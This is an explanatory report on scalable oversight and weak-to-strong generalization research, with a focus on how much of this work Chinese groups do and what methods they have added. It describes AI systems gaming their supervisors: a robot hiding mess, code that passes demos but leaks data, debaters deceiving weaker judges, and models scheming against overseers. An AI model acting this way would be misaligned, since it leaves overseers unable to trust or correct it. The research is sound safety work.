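# Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization in Chinese AI research

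## What is scalable oversight, and what gap is China said to have?

Scalable oversight is the problem of reliably supervising AI systems that outperform the people or models supervising them, and the term also covers proposed methods for doing so. Developers train today's AI assistants largely on human judgement, which works as long as the people judging can tell a good answer from a bad one. Most of the founding proposals came from a few American and British laboratories between 2016 and 2023. Chinese universities and companies have since taken up some of them and shown much less interest in others. Whether that amounts to a gap depends a good deal on what one counts.

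### Where human feedback stops working

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments, then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, describes a hypothetical assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. A reviewer has to decide whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, and whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, but nobody can settle that by reading the code. The training process still needs a rating, so the reviewer gives one, presumably based on whether the demo runs, the comments are tidy and the explanation sounds right. Training then reinforces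 whatever produces those appearances, which can include code that passes the demo but leaks the user's data.

Collecting more ratings doesn't fix this. Random errors would roughly cancel out over many examples, but Burns and colleagues point out that a weak supervisor's errors depend on the particular example, which makes them much harder to correct for. If a hundred reviewers all miss the same subtle security hole, they produce a hundred wrong ratings, and the reward model learns to rate code with that hole as acceptable.

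The example has become less hypothetical since 2023. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) studies oversight in "vibe coding", in which a user describes a program in ordinary language and the AI builds it. A user who doesn't know how to program can't review the codebase, and often can't say exactly what they want.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes two levels of task. People can do some tasks themselves, so a model can learn by copying them. People can't do other tasks, such as a robot backflip, but can recognise when they are done well, and for these human ratings are enough. The paper compares the two levels to P and NP in the theory of computation, which are roughly the problems whose answers a computer can find quickly and those whose answers it can at least check quickly. The million-line program belongs to neither level, because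 the reviewer can't write it or check it.

### Too expensive to judge, or too hard to judge

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) originally defined scalable oversight as the problem facing a designer who knows the right objective, or can at least ask a person about a given case, but lacks the resources to check it often. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot. Ideally the robot's reward would reflect how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. That would take too long for every training example, so the robot learns from signs that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and it can score well by hiding the mess under the rug. They suggested several remedies. In one, the agent sees its true reward only on a small fraction of episodes and has to learn which of the quicker signs predict it. In another,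 called distant supervision, people supply noisy hints or overall statistics instead of judging each case.

The definition most researchers now cite is about ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes scalable oversight as "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". More time wouldn't necessarily enable a person to supervise such a system.

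Any verdict on China depends partly on whether the problem is the cost of human oversight or humans' ability to provide it. If it is cost, anything that saves raters' time counts as progress, including a strong language model that grades weaker models' answers. That grader counts for little if the problem is ability, because it is more capable than the models it grades. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey led from Peking University, includes both the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity that makes some behaviour hard to evaluate at all. Counting Chinese papers by its definition therefore gives a longer list than counting by Bowman's. The claim of a gap is more interesting under the ability definition, because that is the case in which existing methods stop working.

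Scalable oversight was hard to study in 2022 because no systems were broadly better than people, a problem that has since eased in some domains. Bowman and colleagues worked around it with sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which a model's abilities lie between those of ordinary people and those of experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts grade the result at the end.

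Their own trial was a simplified version that used existing answer keys in place of experts. Ten hired participants, five per task, each answered 100 questions. One task used specialist exam questions, and the other used questions about a 5,000-word story that participants had five minutes to get through. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The trial was small, and the researchers reported results for only four of the five participants on each task, because one person in each group did too well unaided to count as a weak supervisor. Still, it showed that researchers can measure oversight before superhuman systems arrive.

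### The main families of methods

Critique assistance is the simplest form of scalable oversight. One model points out flaws in another model's output, and a human uses the critique to judge that output. This helps whenever a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. For example, a reviewer who would never have spotted one bad line in a million may be able to check it once a critic points it out. However, the critique can itself be wrong in ways the reviewer can't see.

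Judged debate deals with that by letting a second model attack the critique and the first reply. In the version proposed by Irving and colleagues, two equally strong models each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a weaker judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and the method rests on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For example, if the question is how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, one debater gives a total for the whole range and a total for the lower half. If the overall total is false, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent says which. The first debater splits that half again and the opponent picks again, until they disagree about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check without counting the primes. Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect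 players, a judge limited to quick computations could settle any question in a class called PSPACE. Theorists believe this class is far larger than the class of questions whose answers such a judge could check unaided.

In practice, the judges are people, and questions rarely split so neatly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from DeepMind, already raised this concern. It is unclear whether the hypothesis holds for statements that nobody can easily fact-check, or whether people can judge fairly when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Both questions are empirical, and a theorem about perfect play doesn't settle them.

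Amplification strengthens the supervisor by letting them delegate. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a scheme in which a person breaks a question too hard to answer directly into easier parts, gives those to AI assistants, and combines their answers. The combined answer is used to train the next assistant, which then helps with harder questions. The 2018 experiments used only algorithmic puzzles, which are straightforward to split up.

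Recursive reward modelling, the central proposal in the DeepMind agenda, applies a similar idea to ratings. People use ordinary human feedback to train an assistant that helps them evaluate outputs. With its help, they can rate a more capable system, which can then help them evaluate the next one. Bowman and colleagues loosely group this method with amplification and self-critique, and the boundaries between the three are blurry.

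In weak-to-strong generalization, researchers train a strong model on imperfect labels from a weaker supervisor, hoping that the student will outperform the supervisor. Burns and colleagues argue that this can work because a strong pretrained model already has much of the relevant knowledge, so the labels need only draw it out. For example, a model that can write complicated code should have some notion of whether the code does what the user asked. In their experiment, small models stood in for human supervisors. The strong students consistently did better than their supervisors, but fell well short of the performance they would have reached with correct labels.

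### Strengthening the supervisor, or getting more out of a weak one

Critique, debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all aim to improve the supervisor's judgement. Weak-to-strong training instead aims to produce a good model without improving the supervisor.

Strengthening the supervisor works if the problem can be broken into parts or if checking an answer is easier than producing one. Weak-to-strong training works if the student model has already learned the right answer in some form, and it fails if the student learns to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues list it as an advantage of their weak-to-strong set-up that it works with any pair of models and needs no human participants, whereas a sandwiching study needs people who lack the skill in question and, in its full form, experts who have it.

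Burns and colleagues use "scalable oversight" only for methods that improve human supervision, and they contrast their own work with it. Chinese authors, and many others, use the label more loosely. Under the strict usage, a Chinese paper on weak-to-strong training is no evidence of Chinese work on scalable oversight, so the gap looks larger by definition alone. The looser usage, which covers both approaches, seems fairer here because both address the same problem and researchers keep combining them. Jan Leike, one of the OpenAI researchers on the 2023 study, described the goal in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* as training a model on questions people can answer so that it also tells the truth on questions they can't. The LessWrong post *scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* similarly suggests that the best protocols may draw on both, at least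 where the models aren't scheming against their overseers.

One of the earliest Chinese papers on the subject also combines scalable oversight with weak-to-strong generalization. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from Beijing Jiaotong University, appeared within about two months of OpenAI's study. It proposed strengthening the weak supervisor first and then using it for weak-to-strong training. For a later phase, it proposed replacing the human supervisor with an automatic evaluator that improves alongside the models it supervises.

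### What people have actually claimed about China

Nobody seems to have written explicitly that Chinese research lacks scalable oversight. The closest published statement is half a sentence on a slide in *The State of AI Safety in China* (14 May 2024), where the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI wrote that Chinese alignment research now included "some preliminary attempts towards scalable oversight". Concordia's evidence was the work of one researcher, Yang Yaodong of Peking University, on sociotechnical alignment and on "weak-to-strong correction", in which a small model corrects a larger model's answers.

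That is not a finding that such work is absent. In context it reads more like good news, since the slide is about alignment work expanding into new topics. The shortfall Concordia did name was in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), which it called "relatively lacking". Its method was also poorly suited to measuring an oversight gap, because it sorted papers into broad categories such as alignment and robustness, with no separate category for scalable oversight. It included only papers on frontier models, and acknowledged that this excluded many safety-relevant papers on smaller ones. Weak-to-strong experiments often use small models, so some may have been left out for that reason alone.

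Research outside China was also preliminary in 2024. That December, Tsinghua University researchers called OpenAI's weak-to-strong study "still very preliminary" in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024). They set out problems it had left open, such as how a strong model can learn robustly from noisy labels and whether several specialised weak models could supervise it together. "Superalignment" was OpenAI's 2023 name for aligning systems much smarter than humans, and Chinese authors adopted it widely. By early 2025, Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* listed scalable oversight among the subjects of new Chinese technical papers.

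A more recent account suggests little gap. The podcaster Nathan Labenz spent two weeks in China in July 2026, and the show notes to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* describe Chinese safety papers as "near one-to-one analogs of Western work". But the papers Labenz picked out concern self-replication, models that behave differently under evaluation, deception, attacks on robot-control models and interpretability. None is about debate, amplification or weak-to-strong training. Roughly ten papers chosen for a podcast can't establish that China lacks such work, though the omission is a reason to look for it.

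So the claim needs sharpening before anyone can test it. There are at least three things it could mean:

- **(a) There is almost no Chinese work on scalable oversight.** This is the easiest version to refute, and the paper by Sang and colleagues already counts against it. It could still be true of particular methods, and there the terminology can mislead. Chinese groups publish on "multi-agent debate", in which several models discuss a question and revise their answers to be more accurate. That usually involves no weaker judge, so it is a way of getting better answers and shouldn't count as judged debate.
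- **(b) There is Chinese work, but less than elsewhere in proportion.** Everything here depends on the denominator, which could be all Chinese safety research or the world's output on oversight. The second of these is small. The compilers of *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) put the number of full-time researchers on weak-to-strong generalization at somewhere between 2 and 20, so a few active Chinese groups could shift the comparison considerably.
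- **(c) There are Chinese papers, but no sustained programmes on debate or amplification.** A programme here means a group that returns to the same protocol over several papers, tests it with judges who really are weaker than the models, and builds on its earlier results. The comparison should be with research programmes abroad, because deployment sets no standard to fall short of: according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such oversight protocols in production.

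## How much Chinese work is there, and who does it?

Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety (the risks of the most capable models) in April 2026, up from an average of 6 a month in mid-2023. Some presumably concern scalable oversight, but press and podcast accounts of the count don't include their share. A rough estimate is possible because Concordia names some of the papers it finds and explains which ones it excludes.

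### The overall count

Concordia AI maintains a database of Chinese preprints and published papers. For the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, which covered April 2023 to May 2024, Concordia counted an average of 6 papers a month over the first seven months and nearly 15 a month over the next six, or about 130 in total. The 2026 edition came out on 14 July, according to the archive of Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives the edition's main figures as around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026.

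The podcaster Nathan Labenz, using the same database for Cognitive Revolution, gave a figure of 50 to 60 papers a month and called it a more than tenfold rise from "a couple" a month in 2023. Concordia's own average for mid-2023 was about three times Labenz's 2023 figure, so the rise is closer to eight- to tenfold.

Output is clearly growing fast, but the figures aren't quite comparable. The early ones are averages over about half a year, while the later ones cover single months, and machine-learning preprints tend to cluster around conference deadlines. The comparison is also valid only if Concordia kept roughly the same inclusion rules between editions.

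Labenz estimated that the English-speaking world produces between 50 and a few hundred papers a month, and concluded that China was behind by a multiple but not by an order of magnitude. This estimate deserves little weight because it came from asking Claude and another chatbot for a rough figure. The range is also so wide that China could already be level or producing a fifth as much.

### What Concordia leaves out

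The effect of the restriction to frontier models depends on how Concordia defined them. The 2024 edition's definition covered GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and anything more advanced, as well as narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering, but excluded GPT-3.

This matters more for weak-to-strong generalization than for most safety topics, because each experiment takes at least three training runs: one for the supervisor, one for the student, and one for a second copy of the student trained on correct labels. Researchers repeat these runs for each pair of models and each task, so a university lab with a limited budget will naturally use small models. A paper whose largest model is the size of GPT-2 falls outside Concordia's dataset, however relevant its results, but one whose student is the smallest Llama 2, with seven billion parameters, presumably qualifies. So the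 rule excludes some weak-to-strong work, but not obviously most of it.

The threshold's effect on later editions depends on whether Concordia raised it. Small open models improved so much between 2024 and 2026 that some cheap ones now beat GPT-3.5 on many tests. If the threshold stayed at its 2024 level, most new weak-to-strong experiments would qualify. If Concordia raised it as the best models improved, small-model studies would still be missing.

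Chinese groups also had only about five months to respond to OpenAI's December 2023 weak-to-strong study before Concordia closed the dataset for its 2024 edition.

A count that starts from safety papers is also likely to be too low for critique models and AI-assisted evaluation, because this work may not be presented as safety research. A team that trains a model to find mistakes in mathematical solutions may present it purely as a way to get better mathematics, and a team that builds an AI grader may present it as a cheaper benchmark. Someone collecting safety papers could reasonably skip both. The count should be more accurate for weak-to-strong training, which fits easily under Concordia's alignment category, and papers on it usually mention superalignment.

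Concordia's count also leaves out most work on AI security, such as the protection of model weights and data. The Chinese term 人工智能安全 covers both AI safety (preventing harm that AI systems cause through accidents or misuse) and AI security (protecting the systems themselves from attack). A count of everything that Chinese researchers publish under the term would be much larger, and oversight would be a smaller share of it.

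### Who counts as Chinese

The 2024 dataset included papers with a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors", which could refer to nationality, employer or place of work. Concordia's list of key research groups gives a better idea of what the phrase meant in practice. Concordia listed a group if at least one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors, who probably guided the research, on three or more papers. Eleven groups qualified, mostly at universities in Beijing and Shanghai.

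The eleven that Concordia counted included Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory in Beijing, and the Responsible AI team at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. ByteDance's US-based researchers had done the relevant work. For a question about research in China, it makes more sense to go by location than ownership, and to ask whether a paper's first or senior authors work at an institution in the mainland. That test keeps Microsoft Research Asia and drops ByteDance's US-based team.

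This choice hardly changes the number of oversight papers. The ByteDance papers that Concordia highlighted are about watermarking and unlearning (making a model forget particular knowledge). Microsoft Research Asia's closest work is a preprint, written with the International Digital Economy Academy, that tries to improve on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model critiques and revises its own answers against written principles. Counting that preprint as oversight would add one paper.

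Including Hong Kong affects the totals more than including Singapore. Concordia highlighted seven technical papers in *AI Safety in China #19*, which covers January to March 2025. Two were about scalable oversight. Researchers at Hong Kong universities worked with mainland colleagues on two others, so excluding those papers would raise oversight's share of the list from two in seven to two in five. Concordia named no Singaporean institution in connection with any of the seven, so counting Singapore would not change this list, though it might change a longer one.

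Leaving out companies would change the count the most. One of the two oversight papers came from Alibaba's DAMO Academy, and the other was joint work by the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu. A count limited to universities and public institutes would exclude the Alibaba paper, and a strict one might also exclude the joint paper.

The rule for assigning papers to countries matters because so much AI research is collaborative. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), a news report on a quarterly index of AI research, put collaborations between institutions at about 60% of AI papers and international ones at 29.9%. Depending on the rule, nearly a third of papers could be assigned to a different country if the second figure is a share of all papers, or about 18% if it is a share of collaborations only. Either way, a claim that China produces, say, 20%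 less than its proportionate share of oversight research would be well within the margin the rule creates.

### How much of it is about oversight

Concordia's monthly count was nearly 15 papers in spring 2024 and about 36 in June 2025, so the first quarter of 2025 probably produced between 45 and 108 papers. The two oversight papers in the newsletter on early 2025 would be, very roughly, 2% to 4% of that.

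This estimate is closer to a lower bound than a best guess, because Concordia picked out only "a few noteworthy papers" from a large number. Two of the seven papers it highlighted were on oversight, but that share is probably much too high, since it partly reflects what the editors found interesting. If oversight kept pace with the rest of the field, applying the lower bound to the 57 papers of April 2026 gives at least one or two oversight papers a month.

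The field is small everywhere, so one or two papers a month is a larger share than it may seem. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that 2 to 20 full-time researchers work on weak-to-strong generalization. It listed four papers under that heading, two of them by Chinese groups.

One is *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) by Hao Lang, Fei Huang and Yongbin Li, the Alibaba paper that Concordia highlighted. The other is *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) by Wei Yao, Wenkai Yang and colleagues. Its last two authors, Yankai Lin and Yong Liu, work at Renmin University of China in Beijing. These are the only two of the four papers with weak-to-strong generalization in the title. Of the other two, one was led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and is about how oversight scales with the gap in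 capability. The other was led from Tübingen in Germany and is about how similarities between models undermine AI oversight.

The number of Chinese authors isn't comparable with the estimate of full-time researchers, because most authors presumably work on other things as well. The four papers have 21 authors between them, 8 of them on the Chinese papers, and that total is already above the top of the estimated range. The three researchers whom the compilers name as representative of the field, Joshua Engels, Nora Belrose and David Baek, wrote neither of the Chinese papers. The compilers may have had the English-speaking safety community in mind, in which case their estimate would be too low for the world as a whole.

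Four papers are far too few to estimate a national share, and another list for the same year would look different. Still, Chinese groups wrote half of the papers on weak-to-strong generalization that a Western survey listed, which makes it hard to argue that they do proportionately little work on the topic.

### Which groups do it

EconoTimes reported that Concordia's 2026 edition identified 28 key safety groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, co-authored roughly one paper in ten. These figures are consistent with Caixin's description of Chinese AI research in general, in which universities and public institutes are the core and a few leading companies and newer laboratories have concentrated influence.

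However, the key safety groups on Concordia's list don't necessarily work on oversight. Fudan University's language-processing group made the 2024 list, and Concordia highlighted its work on unlearning, watermarking, the safety of models that use tools, and teaching AI agents social norms. Only Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University had oversight work among its highlights. A group that published two excellent oversight papers and nothing else on safety would miss the list by one paper.

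Individual papers are therefore a better guide than Concordia's list of groups. The table below covers the Chinese oversight papers that Concordia or the compilers of the *Shallow Review* singled out, plus the early work from Beijing Jiaotong University, the Tsinghua paper on superalignment and the Peking-led survey of alignment. It isn't based on a systematic search of arXiv or conference proceedings, so the count for each group is a minimum.

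| Group | Branch of the agenda | Papers | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peking University | A small model that corrects a larger one's answers; a survey of alignment | 2 | 2023–2024 |
| Beijing Jiaotong University | Weak-to-strong training with a strengthened supervisor | 1 | 2024 |
| Tsinghua University | Open problems in superalignment | 1 | 2024 |
| Alibaba (DAMO Academy) | Debate as an aid to weak-to-strong training | 1 | 2025 |
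| Chinese Academy of Sciences, with Xiaohongshu | Critique, and critique of critique | 1 | 2025 |
| Renmin University of China | Limits of weak-to-strong generalization | 1 | 2025 |

Apart from the survey and the Tsinghua paper, which mainly sets out open problems, four of the five papers are about weak models supervising or correcting stronger ones. Critique is the main subject of one. Debate appears only as a way to improve a weak supervisor, and amplification doesn't appear.

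The shortage of critique papers is weak evidence, because someone collecting safety papers could easily miss them. The shortage of papers on judged debate is stronger evidence, because few people would have two strong models argue in front of a weaker judge unless they were interested in oversight. Such a paper would probably be presented as safety research, so Concordia would have had a good chance of finding it.

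No group in the table has two research papers on the same method. This could mean that China has scattered papers but no sustained programmes. It could also reflect the use of short lists of highlights. A quarterly newsletter or annual review will rarely include two papers by one group on the same method. Distinguishing these explanations would require following each group's publications over several years.

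Some prominent names are missing, including Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the open-weight model developer DeepSeek. The most likely reason is that much of their relevant work is on models that grade or criticise other models' answers, and their researchers often present it as a way to make AI more capable.

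## What have Chinese groups added to the methods of weak-to-strong training?

Chinese groups have published at least ten variations on weak-to-strong training since early 2024. Nearly all start from OpenAI's December 2023 experiment, and most try to fix the same problem with it, which is that the strong model also learns its supervisor's mistakes. Several work well on their own tests, but they are hard to rank because few groups ran each other's methods and some relied on correct answers that a real overseer wouldn't have.

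### OpenAI's original experiment

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. For most tasks they split the training examples in half before the three training runs. They fine-tuned (further trained) the weak supervisor on the first half with correct labels, then used its predictions on the second half as weak labels for the strong student. The third model is a copy of the student trained on correct labels instead. Its score, the "strong ceiling", estimates what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

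The performance gap recovered (PGR) combines the three scores:

PGR = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. PGR can also be negative or above 1. It doesn't show how wide the gap was. If the ceiling is only two points above the supervisor, a gain of one point gives a PGR of 0.5.

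The OpenAI team turned 22 language tasks into yes/no questions. On these, plain fine-tuning on weak labels gave a performance gap recovered (PGR) above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, the PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors and over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to real oversight, the PGR was usually only about 10%.

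To stop the student copying its supervisor's mistakes on the language tasks, Burns and colleagues mainly relied on the auxiliary confidence loss, which trains the student towards a blend of the weak label and its own current answer:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer, rounded to yes or no

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 90%. Plain training pulls the student towards 30%. The method instead rounds the student's 90% up to 100% and averages it with the supervisor's 30%, giving the student's rounded answer a weight of α. For the largest students α is 0.75, so the target is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 100% = 82.5%, close to the student's original answer. α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student learns the task from the supervisor before its own answers carry much weight. The cut-off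 for rounding shifts so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which is appropriate only if about half of the true answers are yes.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly reduced performance when the two models were close in size.

Burns and colleagues repeatedly checked their methods against correct labels during development, although they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process. Nobody supervising a superhuman model could check against correct labels this way, so the score of a method that needs such tuning overstates its usefulness. Burns and colleagues also found that a student can outperform its supervisor and still do worse than the same model without fine-tuning, which happened on chess puzzles with some very weak supervisors.

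### Working out which labels are wrong

A strong model doesn't need weak labels for questions it would get right anyway, and wrong labels can do harm. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) tried to predict which questions the model would get right without weak labels. The same Alibaba researchers wrote the 2025 paper on using debate to improve a weak supervisor.

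The researchers first had the strong model answer school science questions from a dataset called ARC and marked its answers against the key. They used the results to train a classifier that estimates P(IK), for "I know", the probability that the model will answer a new question correctly. When P(IK) is above 0.8, the strong model trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on a mix of the weak label, which gets 90% of the weight, and the labels of similar questions in the same batch.

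They tested the method on three of OpenAI's language tasks: SciQ (science questions), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (common-sense questions about a story). The student was always Qwen-14B, an Alibaba model with 14 billion parameters. The supervisor was either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B, a more accurate small model from the same family as the student. Their comparison is unusually useful because it tests the confidence loss and two earlier Chinese methods in the same setup. The figures are PGRs in per cent.

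| Supervisor and task | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Vision superalignment loss | Reverse KL loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 46 | 61 | 32 | 48 | 65 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 4 | −11 | −8 | 6 | 15 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 21 | 27 | 3 | 31 | 35 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 45 | 59 | 60 | 50 | 71 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 18 | 33 | 26 | 34 | 41 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 21 | 21 | 9 | 31 | 45 |

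*Vision superalignment* (2024), a paper from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab and the University of Sydney, adapts the confidence loss to image models. It sets the balance between the supervisor's label and the student's own prediction separately for each example, instead of using one fixed α. On three text tasks, the method beat plain fine-tuning in only two of six comparisons, and with GPT-2 as supervisor it was worse on all three. These results don't measure how well it works on images, its intended use, but they suggest that the idea doesn't carry over easily to text.

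The reverse KL loss comes from Wei Yao, Yong Liu and colleagues at Renmin University. Ordinary fine-tuning heavily penalises the student for giving a very low probability to an answer that the supervisor rated likely. The reverse KL loss instead penalises it for giving a high probability to an answer that the supervisor rated very unlikely. When the supervisor spreads its probability over several answers, the student is therefore freer to disregard some of them. The gains are modest, but the reverse KL loss beat ordinary fine-tuning in all six comparisons, while the confidence loss did so in only four.

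The selective method performed best in every row, although on BoolQ with the Qwen supervisor it beat another Renmin loss by less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Its students outperformed their supervisors in all six cases, by 4 to 19 points. They still scored well below the ceiling, especially on BoolQ with GPT-2, where the student scored 69% and the ceiling model 90%.

However, the selective method had access to the correct answers to the ARC questions, while its rivals didn't. Lang and colleagues tested a variant that learned from the same answers but never used the classifier to choose between labels. Depending on the task, this variant achieved between about a third and three-quarters of the full method's improvement over plain fine-tuning. So a good part of the gain may come from extra training on correct labels.

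Using correct labels from another task is legitimate in itself, since human overseers will presumably always have reliable answers to some easy questions. But the classifier then has to work on harder questions than the ones it learned from, and the evidence that it can is discouraging. Lang and colleagues measured how often the classifier gives a higher P(IK) to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong, where guessing would score 50%. After training on ARC alone, it scored 89% on SciQ but 64% on Winogrande, a harder set of common-sense puzzles, and 48% on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They conclude that P(IK) generalises to a degree across tasks and difficulties. On maths, however, it did no better than guessing, and hard reasoning is where people will most need something like it.

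Another way to find bad labels is to ask the weak supervisor the same question repeatedly. Shi, Cheng and colleagues at Fudan University, with partners at two other Shanghai institutes, did this in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025). They had the weak model solve each maths problem ten times, kept its most common answer, and measured confidence as the share of attempts that gave that answer. They then dropped every problem with confidence below a threshold and fine-tuned the strong model on the rest.

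But this filter mostly removes hard problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty, the average difficulty of the training set fell from 3.48 to 2.66 as the filter was tightened, and the share of problems on counting and probability fell from 11% to 4%. When the filter required all ten attempts to agree, a student based on Llama 3 70B got 22.6% of the test problems right, while its 8-billion-parameter supervisor got 23.8%.

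They therefore added a second stage, in which the partly trained student attempts the discarded problems and its answers go through the same kind of filter. The confident ones join the training set, and a fresh copy of the strong model trains on everything. With Llama 3 on GSM8K, the supervisor scored 74.8%, plain fine-tuning 75.2%, the two-stage method 81.5% and the ceiling model 80.4%. On MATH, the same four scores were 23.8%, 27.2%, 35.2% and 33.2%. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was about 121% on both.

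On GSM8K, a PGR above 100% means that the student answered only about 15 more of the 1,319 questions correctly than the ceiling model did. Still, the "ceiling" isn't a true limit. Fine-tuning on a dataset's official solutions may not be the best way to use correct answers, and models may learn more easily from solutions that another model wrote.

The bigger problem is that these figures come from whichever of many threshold settings scored best on the test set. This hardly matters for Llama 3 on GSM8K, where even the worst of 16 two-stage settings had a PGR of 82%, against 7% for plain fine-tuning. It matters a lot for a DeepSeek supervisor and student on MATH, where plain fine-tuning had a PGR of 66%, four of the seven first-stage thresholds did worse, and the best reached 120%. An overseer without correct answers could not tell which threshold to use. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that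 the best thresholds vary significantly between tasks and leave automatic selection to future work. The 500-question MATH test also somewhat overstated the method's performance, since the two-stage setting with a PGR of 127% on it had 107% on a set of 5,000.

They compared their method only with plain fine-tuning, but one of their tests closely matches an experiment by Lang and colleagues, with Qwen-1.8B supervising Qwen-14B on SciQ. The supervisor scored 83.8% in both papers, and the scores for plain fine-tuning and the ceiling model agree to within half a point. The student's accuracy was 89.7% with two-stage filtering, 89.5% with OpenAI's confidence loss, and 90.6% with the selective method. On a yes/no task, repeated sampling seems to be about as good as the confidence loss, which was OpenAI's original remedy.

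That fits an early negative result from OpenAI. Burns and colleagues tried training only on the 5% to 20% of weak labels the supervisor was most confident in, and found that this stopped helping once the labels were 70% to 80% accurate. Filtering probably works better on maths because a word problem has many possible wrong answers, so ten attempts rarely agree on the same one, as they easily can on a yes/no question.

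### Supervising answers that aren't yes or no

OpenAI's confidence loss needs a short list of possible answers, so it doesn't extend naturally to a worked solution or an essay. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), by Yang, Ma and Liu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Fudan University, was among the first papers to take on this problem. Because of this limitation, they compared their method with plain fine-tuning and simple prompting, not with the confidence loss.

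The experiments used three weak models, each fine-tuned on half of the training problems and their correct solutions. The strong model, Llama 2 70B, saw only the questions from the other half. It did poorly when simply fine-tuned on the weak models' solutions. With Google's Gemma 2B as the supervisor, the strong model got 29.0% on GSM8K, compared with the supervisor's 25.2%. On MATH it got 10.0%, below the supervisor's 11.6%.

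Their own method has two stages. In the first, both models attempt each problem, and the strong model gets four of the weak model's solutions, right or wrong, as examples. The team keeps only the problems on which both models reach the same final answer. On GSM8K, 88% of the answers kept were correct, even though Gemma could solve only about a quarter of the test problems. The strong model then trains on both models' solutions to the kept problems, and the process can repeat.

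The second stage uses the weak model's mistakes. The improved strong model attempts each problem ten times, and if at least six attempts agree, the team treats that answer as correct. In one problem, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The weak model left out the doubling and answered 15, while the strong model's most common answer was 25. The team turned such cases into pairs of a better and a worse solution and trained the strong model to prefer the better one, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) or a variant of it. DPO does this without a separate reward model.

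With Gemma as the supervisor on GSM8K, the student's accuracy was 56.0% after the first stage and 64.5% after the second. The student far exceeded its supervisor, but it is less clear how much the supervisor contributed, because the untrained strong model already scored 56.5% when given only the four weak examples. So the first stage mostly avoided the damage that plain fine-tuning does.

The second stage is better evidence that a weak supervisor can be useful. When Yang and colleagues reran it with Llama 2 7B as the supervisor and made the pairs entirely from the strong model's own solutions, accuracy stayed at about 62%. It rose to 66% when the pairs included the weak model's solutions. The weak model seems to have helped by making mistakes that the strong model could learn to avoid.

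Gains on MATH were much smaller, and ordinary DPO reduced accuracy with all three supervisors. The variant raised the Gemma-supervised student to 16.0%. On the two hardest levels, students trained with the variant beat the model trained on correct solutions.

Correct answers influenced the design. The team ran only one round of the first stage on MATH because it had checked the filtered answers and found most of them wrong. It also split the data into two training halves and a test set, with no separate validation set for choosing settings.

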